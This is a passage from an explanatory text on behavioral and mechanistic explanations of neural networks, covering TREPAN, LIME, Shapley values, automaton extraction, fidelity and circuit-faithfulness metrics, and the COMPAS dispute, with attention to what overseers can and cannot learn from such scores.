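Suppose an analyst runs this version of TREPAN on the toy network, with training data in which each of the 20 inputs is on half the time, independently of the others. The best single test is any one of inputs 1 to 3. When input 1 is on, for example, the network outputs yes about 75% of the time, and 25% when it is off. Adding the other two inputs produces the test "at least 2 of inputs 1 to 3".

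When a case passes the test, the network always outputs yes. When a case fails, the network outputs no 1,023 times out of 1,024, above the 95% that the stopping rule requires. Both branches therefore become leaves, and the finished explanation is the single rule "yes if at least 2 of inputs 1 to 3 are on".

This rule matches the network on 99.95% of random inputs. It is wrong on the other 1 in 2,048, where fewer than two of inputs 1 to 3 are on and inputs 11 to 20 are all on. Unit B does not appear in the explanation.

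Craven's thesis uses a stricter stopping rule, under which a branch becomes a leaf only if every case seen there has the same answer. TREPAN also gathers 10,000 cases per node. About ten of those would turn B on, so TREPAN would keep splitting, but it could still miss a rarer combination.

### How well the trees matched real networks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters in DNA, recognizing protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. For comparison, they learned trees directly from the data with two existing algorithms, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, the second of which uses m-of-n tests as TREPAN does. All figures come from test cases that the algorithms had not used.

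| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of ID2-of-3 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

On every task, the extracted trees were more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The extracted trees also had fewer tests. For protein coding they averaged 10, compared with 155 for C4.5, but each m-of-n test can contain several conditions.

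Yet the promoter tree disagreed with its network on 14.3% of cases. Each case has only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree on 12.4%, so both were wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8%. The tree therefore reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives about 90% for heart disease. An overseer who studied the promoter tree to learn where the network fails would have missed most of those failures, even though the tree was a good classifier.

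Craven's thesis reports somewhat higher fidelity with more queries and a limit of 31 tests: 89.1% for promoters and 96.0% for heart disease. It also reports an exception to the pattern in accuracy. When predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, trees learned by an improved version of ID2-of-3 were right 85.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for TREPAN's. Craven attributes this largely to the size limit, since the directly learned trees averaged 137 tests and TREPAN's about 26.

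Craven also tested whether the queries help by running TREPAN with only the training examples. Fidelity fell on three of six tasks and barely changed on two. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, it rose considerably. Many of that task's inputs depended on one another, so drawing their values separately produced misleading queries. When Craven ignored the training data and gave every possible input value an equal chance, fidelity on the telephone task became much worse still. An overseer who builds a surrogate therefore needs a realistic source of inputs as well as the ability to query the model.

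Some disagreements also matter less than others. One of Craven's networks controlled elevators in a simulated building, deciding whether a car should stop at a floor or continue. A tree with four tests chose the same action about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements came when the network gave the two actions nearly equal value, so the tree's agreement with the network was higher than the overall figure when one action had a clearly higher value.

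Later methods follow the same procedure but find the surrogate differently. TREPAN adds one test at a time and never reconsiders earlier ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that programs that find the best possible tree of a given size can use a network's answers in place of true labels. A language model can also write the surrogate after querying the model being explained, as in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026).

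### LIME: a simple formula around one input

Sometimes no readable tree can describe a whole model well. A local surrogate only has to imitate the model on inputs similar to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works with any classifier.

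To explain a decision about a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a formula that gives each word a weight. For images, it grays out patches instead of removing words. The formula it looks for is the g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x is the input to explain, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's experiments, the penalty is simply a limit on how many words or patches the formula may use. L measures how badly the formula fits the model's answers:

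L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, z′ lists the parts that remain, and the weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z becomes less similar to x. A mistake on a copy missing one word therefore counts more than a mistake on a copy missing most of its words.

Take the toy network with inputs 1, 2 and 7 on and the rest off, and treat each "on" input as a word that LIME can remove. There are eight possible copies, and the network says yes (1) only for the two that keep both input 1 and input 2. If all eight copies count equally, the best-fitting formula is

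g = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0z₇

where each z is 1 if the copy keeps that input and 0 if not. The formula correctly gives input 7 no weight and treats inputs 1 and 2 as equally important. But it gives 0.75 for the original input, where the network gives 1, because adding up separate weights can't express the fact that both inputs are needed. Giving the nearest copies more weight improves the fit at the original input and worsens it elsewhere. And since this version of LIME only removes things, it never turns on inputs 11 to 20, so it can't discover unit B from here however many copies it makes.

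Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A linear formula may fit badly even close to the input, and some reasons cannot be expressed using the parts LIME removes. For example, no single patch explains why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They suggest reporting how well the formula fits the sampled copies, which would at least alert readers to the first problem.

A local explanation can still reveal a flaw that doesn't show up in an accuracy score. One classifier in the LIME paper sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to that dataset,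 which would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

### Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on how quickly πₓ shrinks with distance, and LIME's inventors chose πₓ by judgment. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) looked for a way to derive the weights from stated principles. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide a group's winnings among its members.

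The idea is to start with none of the input's features present and add them one at a time, noting how much each one changes the model's output. The size of the change can depend on what is already there, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In symbols,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The factor with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

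Suppose again that inputs 1, 2 and 7 of the toy network are on, and that "absent" means off. Input 1 changes the answer only if input 2 is already present, which happens in half of the orders, so its value is 1/2. Input 2 also gets 1/2, and input 7 gets 0. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on instead, each gets 1/3. A method that removes one input at a time would score all three zero, because any two are enough for a yes.

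Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores plus the model's output with no features present must add up to its output for the full input. A feature that is missing from the input must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. LIME's formula for the toy network fails the first requirement because it adds up to 0.75 instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee also find a weighting that makes LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values, and call the result Kernel SHAP. Calculating the values exactly can require the model's output for every subset of features, over a million for 20 features, so in practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample of subsets.

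The proof doesn't specify what "absent" means. An absent input can be set to "off" or replaced with a random value, and this choice can change the explanation even when the network and its input stay the same. In the toy network with inputs 1, 2 and 7 on, random replacement gives inputs 1 and 2 a value of 1/3 each and input 3 a value of −1/6 (ignoring the tiny effect of unit B). Input 3 now counts as evidence against a yes, because it is off when it might have been on.

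Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the features). So an overseer who receives a list of Shapley values also needs to know what the developer substituted for the absent features.

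### Using the internals to find counterexamples

The methods described so far choose their queries without looking inside the network. An eclectic method can use the network's internals to choose better queries. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, the state vector, after each symbol.

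The explanation is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol. It accepts or rejects a sequence depending on the state it ends in. For example, an automaton that accepts sequences with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every 1.

Weiss and colleagues build the automaton with L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm asks whether a particular sequence is accepted, which the network can answer directly. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, asks for a sequence on which the automaton fails. No network can answer an equivalence query, and trying random sequences may take a long time to reveal a difference between the automaton and the network.

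Their solution is to make a second, rough automaton from the network's state vectors and compare it with the one L* proposes:

1. Divide the space of possible state vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one state.
2. Trace sequences through both automata until the two conflict.
3. Run the network on the sequences involved in the conflict.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton, give L* that sequence as a counterexample.
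5. If the network contradicts the rough automaton instead, split one of its regions and start the comparison again.

Every counterexample is real, because the method checks it against the network's answer. But if the two automata eventually agree, this doesn't prove that either matches the network, because both could be wrong on the same inputs.

One experiment used two networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. Random strings of letters and parentheses are almost never balanced, so random testing is poor at distinguishing a good automaton from a bad one. With random testing, L* produced automata that handled parentheses nested two or three deep and matched the networks on 87% and 94% of the training sequences. With the search through internal states, the automata handled eight levels and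 matched on 99.98%. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that one of the networks accepted as balanced, while random testing found no such sequence.

A network for recognizing simple email addresses had a more obvious fault, even though it was right on all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search soon found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" too. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

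However, the automaton for the email network failed. It had grown to 134 states when the researchers checked it, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. An overseer would still have learned something important from this run, because anyone can enter "25.net" into the network and see the mistake without trusting the explanation that revealed it.

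### Extracting automata from transformers

Weiss and colleagues' search relies on the state vector of a recurrent network, which a transformer doesn't have. More recent work has returned to using queries alone. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin and colleagues describe a query-only method that won first place in a competition on extracting simple models from both types of network. Access to a network's internals therefore doesn't always determine how good the extracted automaton is.

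da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, took a method that had searched a recurrent network's internal states and replaced the search with random sampling. The method learns rules for nested structures such as brackets. For the i-th proposed automaton, it draws

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

samples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369. The formula keeps the chance of ever accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than 1% of such samples below 5%. It promises nothing about inputs that the sampling rarely produces.

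The older method also never ran the network on sequences with unbalanced brackets, and recorded them as rejected. When da Silva and Yovine ran a transformer trained on balanced brackets on those sequences, the learned automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53. The transformer was accepting sequences it should have rejected, which the older method had missed by not testing them.

### What behavioral methods gain

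Behavioral methods need no access to the weights and make no assumptions about how the model works. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could extract a decision tree from a system that isn't a neural network, such as one that classifies each case by finding similar past cases.

Craven used this generality in the telephone task. The model was a group of twenty networks that combined their predictions, with about 10,800 weights and biases in total. A decompositional method would have had to describe each network and then how their predictions were combined. TREPAN treated the group as one function. Its trees had fewer than ten tests on average and matched the group's answers on 89.3% of test cases.

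How long a behavioral method takes depends on the number of queries and the time per query. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction made by a combination of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. An explanation for a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes. Both used the same procedure, and an overseer would need the same code for either.

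## What does a fidelity score measure, and what does it leave out?

The surrogate that TREPAN found for the toy network, "yes if at least 2 of inputs 1 to 3 are on", matches the network on 99.95% of random inputs. When inputs 11 to 20 are all on, it matches only 50% of the time, because the network always outputs yes and the rule does so half the time. The two tests differ only in their evaluation distribution, meaning the set of test inputs and how often each one occurs. A fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing both the evaluation distribution and what a useless explanation would have scored.

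### Agreement, squared disagreement and skill

Let f be the network and g the explanation. When both output a plain yes or no, the usual score is the agreement rate, the share of test inputs where g(x) = f(x), which estimates Zhou's fidelity. But many networks output a probability, and rounding it to yes or no discards most of the information. If a network gives one loan applicant a 51% chance of default and another a 99% chance, both become a yes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, keeps the probabilities and calculates the squared disagreement:

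D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

Here X is a random input from the evaluation distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. If the network outputs 0.9 on an input and the surrogate outputs 0.7, the squared disagreement is 0.04. A lower value means the surrogate matches the network more closely.

The measure comes from weather forecasting, where the Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). If the chance of rain is 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and a forecast of 0.7 has 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13. The difference is 0.04, which is also the squared gap between the two forecasts. Squared disagreement is therefore the extra expected error from using the surrogate's forecast instead of the network's, if the network's probability is correct.

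Both scores can look good for an explanation that contains no information. If a fraud detector outputs no 95% of the time, the explanation "always no" has 95% fidelity, although it never identifies a case where the detector outputs yes. Burger's remedy is a skill score, which compares the explanation with a stated reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the explanation is worse than the reference. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, squared disagreement is the share of mismatches, so "always no" has a disagreement of 0.05. A surrogate with 97% fidelity then has a skill of 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4, and one with 94% fidelity has a skill of −0.2. If the detector had output no only half the time, 97% fidelity would give a skill of 0.94.

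Skill also depends on the chosen reference. Always forecasting a 5% chance of yes gives a disagreement of 0.0475, slightly less than "always no". Using that forecast as the reference lowers the 97% surrogate's skill to 0.37. Skill is still an average, so it doesn't show which cases the surrogate gets wrong. The 97% surrogate might match the detector on every no but miss three of every five yeses, the cases an overseer of a fraud detector would care about most.

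### Low fidelity near the explained input

Averaging is a particular problem for local surrogates such as LIME's formulas, which are supposed to describe a model near one input. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane, then picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Burger scattered 3,000 random points around each place, fitted a simple logistic formula to the network's answers there, and tested the formula on another 4,500 points from the same scatter.

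| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The reference was a constant equal to the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. The overall disagreement is about half the disagreement near the explained input, because only 4.3% of the test points were near it. At the explained inputs, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. On its own, the overall skill of 0.742 makes the explanation look much better than it was at the input it was meant to explain.

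These were hard cases because Burger chose places where the network's answer was about to change, and a narrower scatter would probably have given a better fit. But nearby points become scarcer as features are added. With ten features instead of two and the same kind of scatter, only one or two points in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the center.

### Impossible test inputs

Random test points may also describe cases that can't exist. Burger took five numerical features from US census records (age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours) and added random noise from a bell curve, as some explanation methods do. About 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have neither gains nor losses. For them, noise makes each of the two values negative half the time, so at least one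 is negative in 1 − ½ × ½ = 75% of cases. Preserving the correlations between features did not help (73.2%, compared with 72.9% when they were not preserved). Resampling real records from similar people produced no violations.

The 73% figure applies to those samplers and features. With a different set of two numerical and four categorical features, such as occupation, LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint only 0.2% of the time. But a separate check for unusual combinations flagged 36% of its samples, compared with 10% of held-out real records. Such inputs can raise or lower a surrogate's fidelity score without affecting how well it matches the model on real cases.

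Even on realistic inputs, a fidelity score may not determine which features matter. In Burger's last experiment, the model was a random forest (a large group of decision trees), and the test inputs were data from real people similar to the one whose case the surrogate explained. Shuffling the features among the records used for fitting changed the top-ranked feature in 20% of explanations, while the average squared disagreement barely moved, from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Just drawing a fresh sample of records changed the top feature in 8%. Two surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can therefore identify different features as the one that counted most against an applicant.

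### Scoring a circuit

Researchers who explain language models through circuits use similar scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define circuit error as 1 minus the agreement rate between the circuit and the full model. It is more common to compare how strongly the two prefer the right answer. Let m be the logit of the right next word minus the logit of a wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, use

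score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If these three have preferences of 4, 3.4 and 1, the circuit scores 2.4/3 = 0.8. The formula can be rearranged as

score = 1 − (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

which has the same form as skill, with the fully ablated model as the reference.

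Papers on circuits call this score "faithfulness", but it measures fidelity, because it compares outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a match in outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and a match in the internal steps "explanatory faithfulness". When an overseer reads that a circuit is "85% faithful", the figure nearly always measures behavioural faithfulness.

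Unlike squared disagreement, the circuit score keeps the sign of the gap, so it can exceed 1. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored 3.48, so its output favored the right answer far more strongly than the model's did. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) accepts a circuit at 85% or more and does not cap values above 100%. Overshoot matters to an overseer because a circuit that does the task better than the model has left out whatever makes the model perform worse. Bewley objected to explanations that outperform their network for the same reason.

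Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures. They score circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot the score against the size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, so scores above 1 raise it. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so scores above and below 1 both count as errors. The second measure suits an overseer better. On a task in the small language model GPT-2, the best method had a distance of 0.02. Randomly chosen connections had a distance of 0.75, the same as a method whose circuits recovered nothing even with half of the connections included.

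*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also uses random connections as a reference, and all 75 of its circuits beat each of 100 random sets of the same size. The result is therefore not due to chance, but random connections are an easy reference to beat, much like always answering "no".

A circuit can also reproduce the behavior while the model has other ways of producing it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds a completeness score, measured by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. For example, the rewired toy network has a separate unit for each pair among inputs 1 to 3. With all three inputs on, a single pair unit passes the first test but fails the second, because the other two pair units keep the output at yes.

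### How the ablation changes the score

All these scores depend on what replaces an ablated part. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrated this on the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who discovered the circuit had replaced each component outside it with that component's average activation on similar sentences containing three different names. They reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

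Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, and the median went well above 100% in the version that best matched the discoverers' description of the circuit. The score fell when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

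The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the model's. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%, even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the GPT-2 data, scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit's good average did not mean that it reproduced the model's behavior on each prompt.

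Even careful measurements are sensitive to the choice of ablation, because different ablations remove different information. Replacing a component with its average removes only the information that varies between the test inputs. If inputs 11 to 20 of the toy network are on in every test case, unit B's average activation is 1, so averaging leaves B on and makes it look irrelevant. Setting B to zero changes the answer whenever A is off. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. One connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input, so it belonged to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement from another input. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to search for the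 circuit and to define it.

So a circuit score measures something narrower than it seems to. In the GPT-2 example, zero ablation tests how the model completes the whole sentence, including how it determines that a name should come next. Average ablation holds that step fixed and tests only how the model picks between names.

Later work has made the choice of replacement value more explicit but has not settled it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing a component with whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions. *MIB* fixes one contrasting input for each test input, so that all circuits are tested the same way. A public competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopted its scores. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main results, acknowledges that zero is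 arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with averages as a check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that it was much harder to get its circuits to pass even part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from any input the explanation treats as equivalent.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits by swapping in activations from a contrasting prompt. When the researchers swapped in average activations instead, accuracy on one coding task fell to 0.00 for the circuits in two models but was still 0.92 for the circuit in a third. An overseer could not have predicted from the original scores which circuits would stay accurate.

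### Swapping one internal value

Interchange intervention accuracy comes closer to testing an explanation's internal steps. The analyst writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, and says which activations hold each of its intermediate values. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with addition. For 17 + 25, the hypothetical algorithm adds 7 and 5, carries a one and outputs 42. For 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. If the analyst takes the "carry" value from the second sum and inserts it into the first, the algorithm outputs 32. The analyst then does the same with the activations that supposedly hold the carry. If the model also outputs 32, the pair counts as a match. The score is the share of matching pairs:

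interchange accuracy = (pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all pairs)

If both inputs in every pair are the same, the swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary agreement, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. With different inputs, the score can detect differences that queries can't. For example, suppose the claim is that one unit of the toy network records whether at least two of inputs 1 to 3 are on. Unit A passes the test. In the rewired network, an analyst might propose the unit for inputs 1 and 2. If the claim were true of that unit, then with all three inputs on, replacing its activation with its value when only input 3 is on would change the answer to no. The other pair units keep the answer at yes. The claim becomes correct again if the analyst swaps all three pair units together, so the test applies jointly to the algorithm and its supposed location.

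However, a perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears if the analyst has too much freedom in translating activations into the algorithm's values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some translation fits any network to any algorithm perfectly. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with the two names in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A flexible translation can in effect do the computation that the analyst credits to the network. Limiting the translation to linear functions avoids the problem, but only by assuming that the network stores information linearly. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in this field, asks researchers to state such assumptions openly. Like "always no", an untrained network would also make a good reference here, because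 we learn little about the trained network from an explanation that fits an untrained one equally well.

Interchange accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show where the algorithm fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore proposes finding the groups of inputs on which the algorithm holds. *MIB* leaves out every example on which the model gives a wrong answer. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but an overseer would learn nothing from the score about the model's mistakes.

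### Answers, causes and mechanism

Two models can give the same answers while relying on different inputs. Even when they rely on the same inputs, their internal steps can differ. A team at Meta measured agreement in answers, inputs and internal steps in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which compares eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

The main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For each question, the researchers calculated a model's log-odds, which is the log-probability of "true" minus the log-probability of "false". They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and took the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. If the log-odds are 3 with a sentence and 1 without it, the sentence has an attribution of 2. Two models agree on causes if the same deletions move their log-odds in the same direction by similar amounts.

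The measure of agreement was r², the squared correlation, which is also a kind of skill score. It shows how much better one model's numbers predict the other's than a constant would, after the best possible rescaling. If one model's log-odds were always twice another's, their r² would be 1 despite large squared differences between them.

| Comparison | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (log-odds) | All pairs | 0.718 |
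| Causes (effect of deleting each sentence) | All pairs | 0.451 |
| Attention to each sentence | Open pairs | 0.904 |
| How far a deletion moves the final activations | Open pairs | 0.843 |
| How closely that movement points toward an answer | Open pairs | 0.201 |
| One model's attention, as a predictor of another's causes | Open to all | 0.002 |

Agreement on answers was higher than agreement on causes for all 55 pairs of models. Random variation between runs explains very little of this gap, because repeated runs of the same model agreed with an r² above 0.9. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on causes fell to 0.168. Changing the models' standing instructions on another task had a similar effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very similar answers (0.84), but new instructions shifted their answers in almost unrelated ways (0.095).

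The last row of the table is the basis for what the paper calls an access-validity inversion. Attention patterns, which require white-box access, were very similar across open models but almost useless for predicting which sentences mattered. Deleting sentences measured directly which ones mattered, and it needs only an interface that reports probabilities. An overseer who found that two models attend to the same words would have little reason to conclude that those words drive both models' answers.

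But the inversion arises partly because the researchers define a sentence's importance as the effect of deleting it, so an experiment that deletes sentences is bound to measure it best. Attention is also never negative, so unlike an attribution, it cannot show which answer a sentence favors. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effect, attention explained about 20% of the variation in its size. Another internal measure, the distance that deleting a sentence of the passage moved one model's final activations, explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions for those sentences. The paper did not test circuits, activation patching or sparse features, so its result is a reason to be wary of attention and similar summaries, but not of white-box access in general.

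The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on causes depends on which questions are included. Part of the 0.718 comes from models agreeing on whether the answer is true or false, which splits their log-odds into two clusters and raises the correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "false", agreement was 0.407 on answers and 0.429 on causes. Among questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right, it was roughly 0.2 on answers and 0.5 on causes, the reverse of the overall order. The overall figure is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because pairs of models that agreed more on answers nearly always agreed more on causes too.

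The study covers only classification tasks with a fixed set of answers, while most uses of language models involve open-ended text. It also omits the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide probabilities. None of the models it tested had been trained to imitate another, so 0.451 doesn't show how well a fitted surrogate like TREPAN's tree would identify causes. Burger's shuffled records suggest that fitted surrogates can also agree with a model while ranking its inputs differently, but that study used much simpler models.

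A stand-in model can still be informative on some questions. The researchers used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on one sentence, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Selecting the questions where Qwen was most confident in its answer did not raise its success rate.

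## When have behavioral explanations looked right and been wrong?

Two surrogates can match a model about equally well and still differ on which feature mattered most, and you can't tell from their fidelity scores which, if either, is right. The best-known dispute over such an explanation concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

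### Rudin's objections to surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate must be wrong on some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about one case in ten. A user who doesn't know which cases it gets wrong can't rely on any of its explanations, or on the model.

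Exact explanations are possible, but they present a dilemma. DeepRED's 128 rules for parity matched their network perfectly, though hardly anyone could read them. Rudin argues that an explanation both exact and readable would show that the complicated model was unnecessary.

Rudin's other objection is that even a surrogate that is almost never wrong may use completely different features from the model. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could predict the model's answers fairly well from race. The explanation for a prediction would then be "because they are black", even though the model used age and criminal history.

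### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS isn't a neural network, but outsiders have to study it through its scores because its developer, Northpointe, has published only an outline of the formula that calculates them from 137 questionnaire items. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organization did this for Broward County, Florida. The journalists fitted a logistic formula to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The formula used each defendant's race, sex, age band, prior offenses, type of charge, and whether they reoffended within two years to predict whether they got a medium or high score.

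The fitted formula gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no new offense. It gives a Black man of the same age and record a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after controlling for the other factors.

Rudin objects to reading this as evidence that COMPAS itself uses race. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct how the score depends on age. Northpointe's outline implies that the score falls linearly with age. The lowest scores at each age should then form a straight line, but they formed a curve. Each extra year lowered the raw score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this effect, they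 found that the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

ProPublica's formula uses three age bands and is not linear in age, as they describe it, but the bands cause a similar problem. By the reconstructed curve, age alone makes a 26-year-old's raw score about 0.7 points higher than a 44-year-old's, yet ProPublica's formula puts both in the same band. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average, the formula would count part of the effect of age as an effect of race. The public data also lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. Any of these items that correlates with race could produce an apparent effect of race.

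The reconstruction is itself a behavioral explanation, and Rudin and colleagues concede that only Northpointe could verify it. In 2020, Jackson and Mendoza disputed the group's reading of the published equation, which Jackson and Mendoza considered an informal description. The reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, suggests that the real equation may transform age in some undisclosed way, and that practitioners and reporters might misread it too. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a response by criminologists to ProPublica's reporting, concludes that ProPublica failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. So the claim that COMPAS relies on race is unsupported, but it could still be true.

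Another of ProPublica's findings doesn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. This finding compares scores with outcomes, so it holds whatever COMPAS relies on. But it doesn't show what causes the disparity either. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was just as unequal by the same measure.

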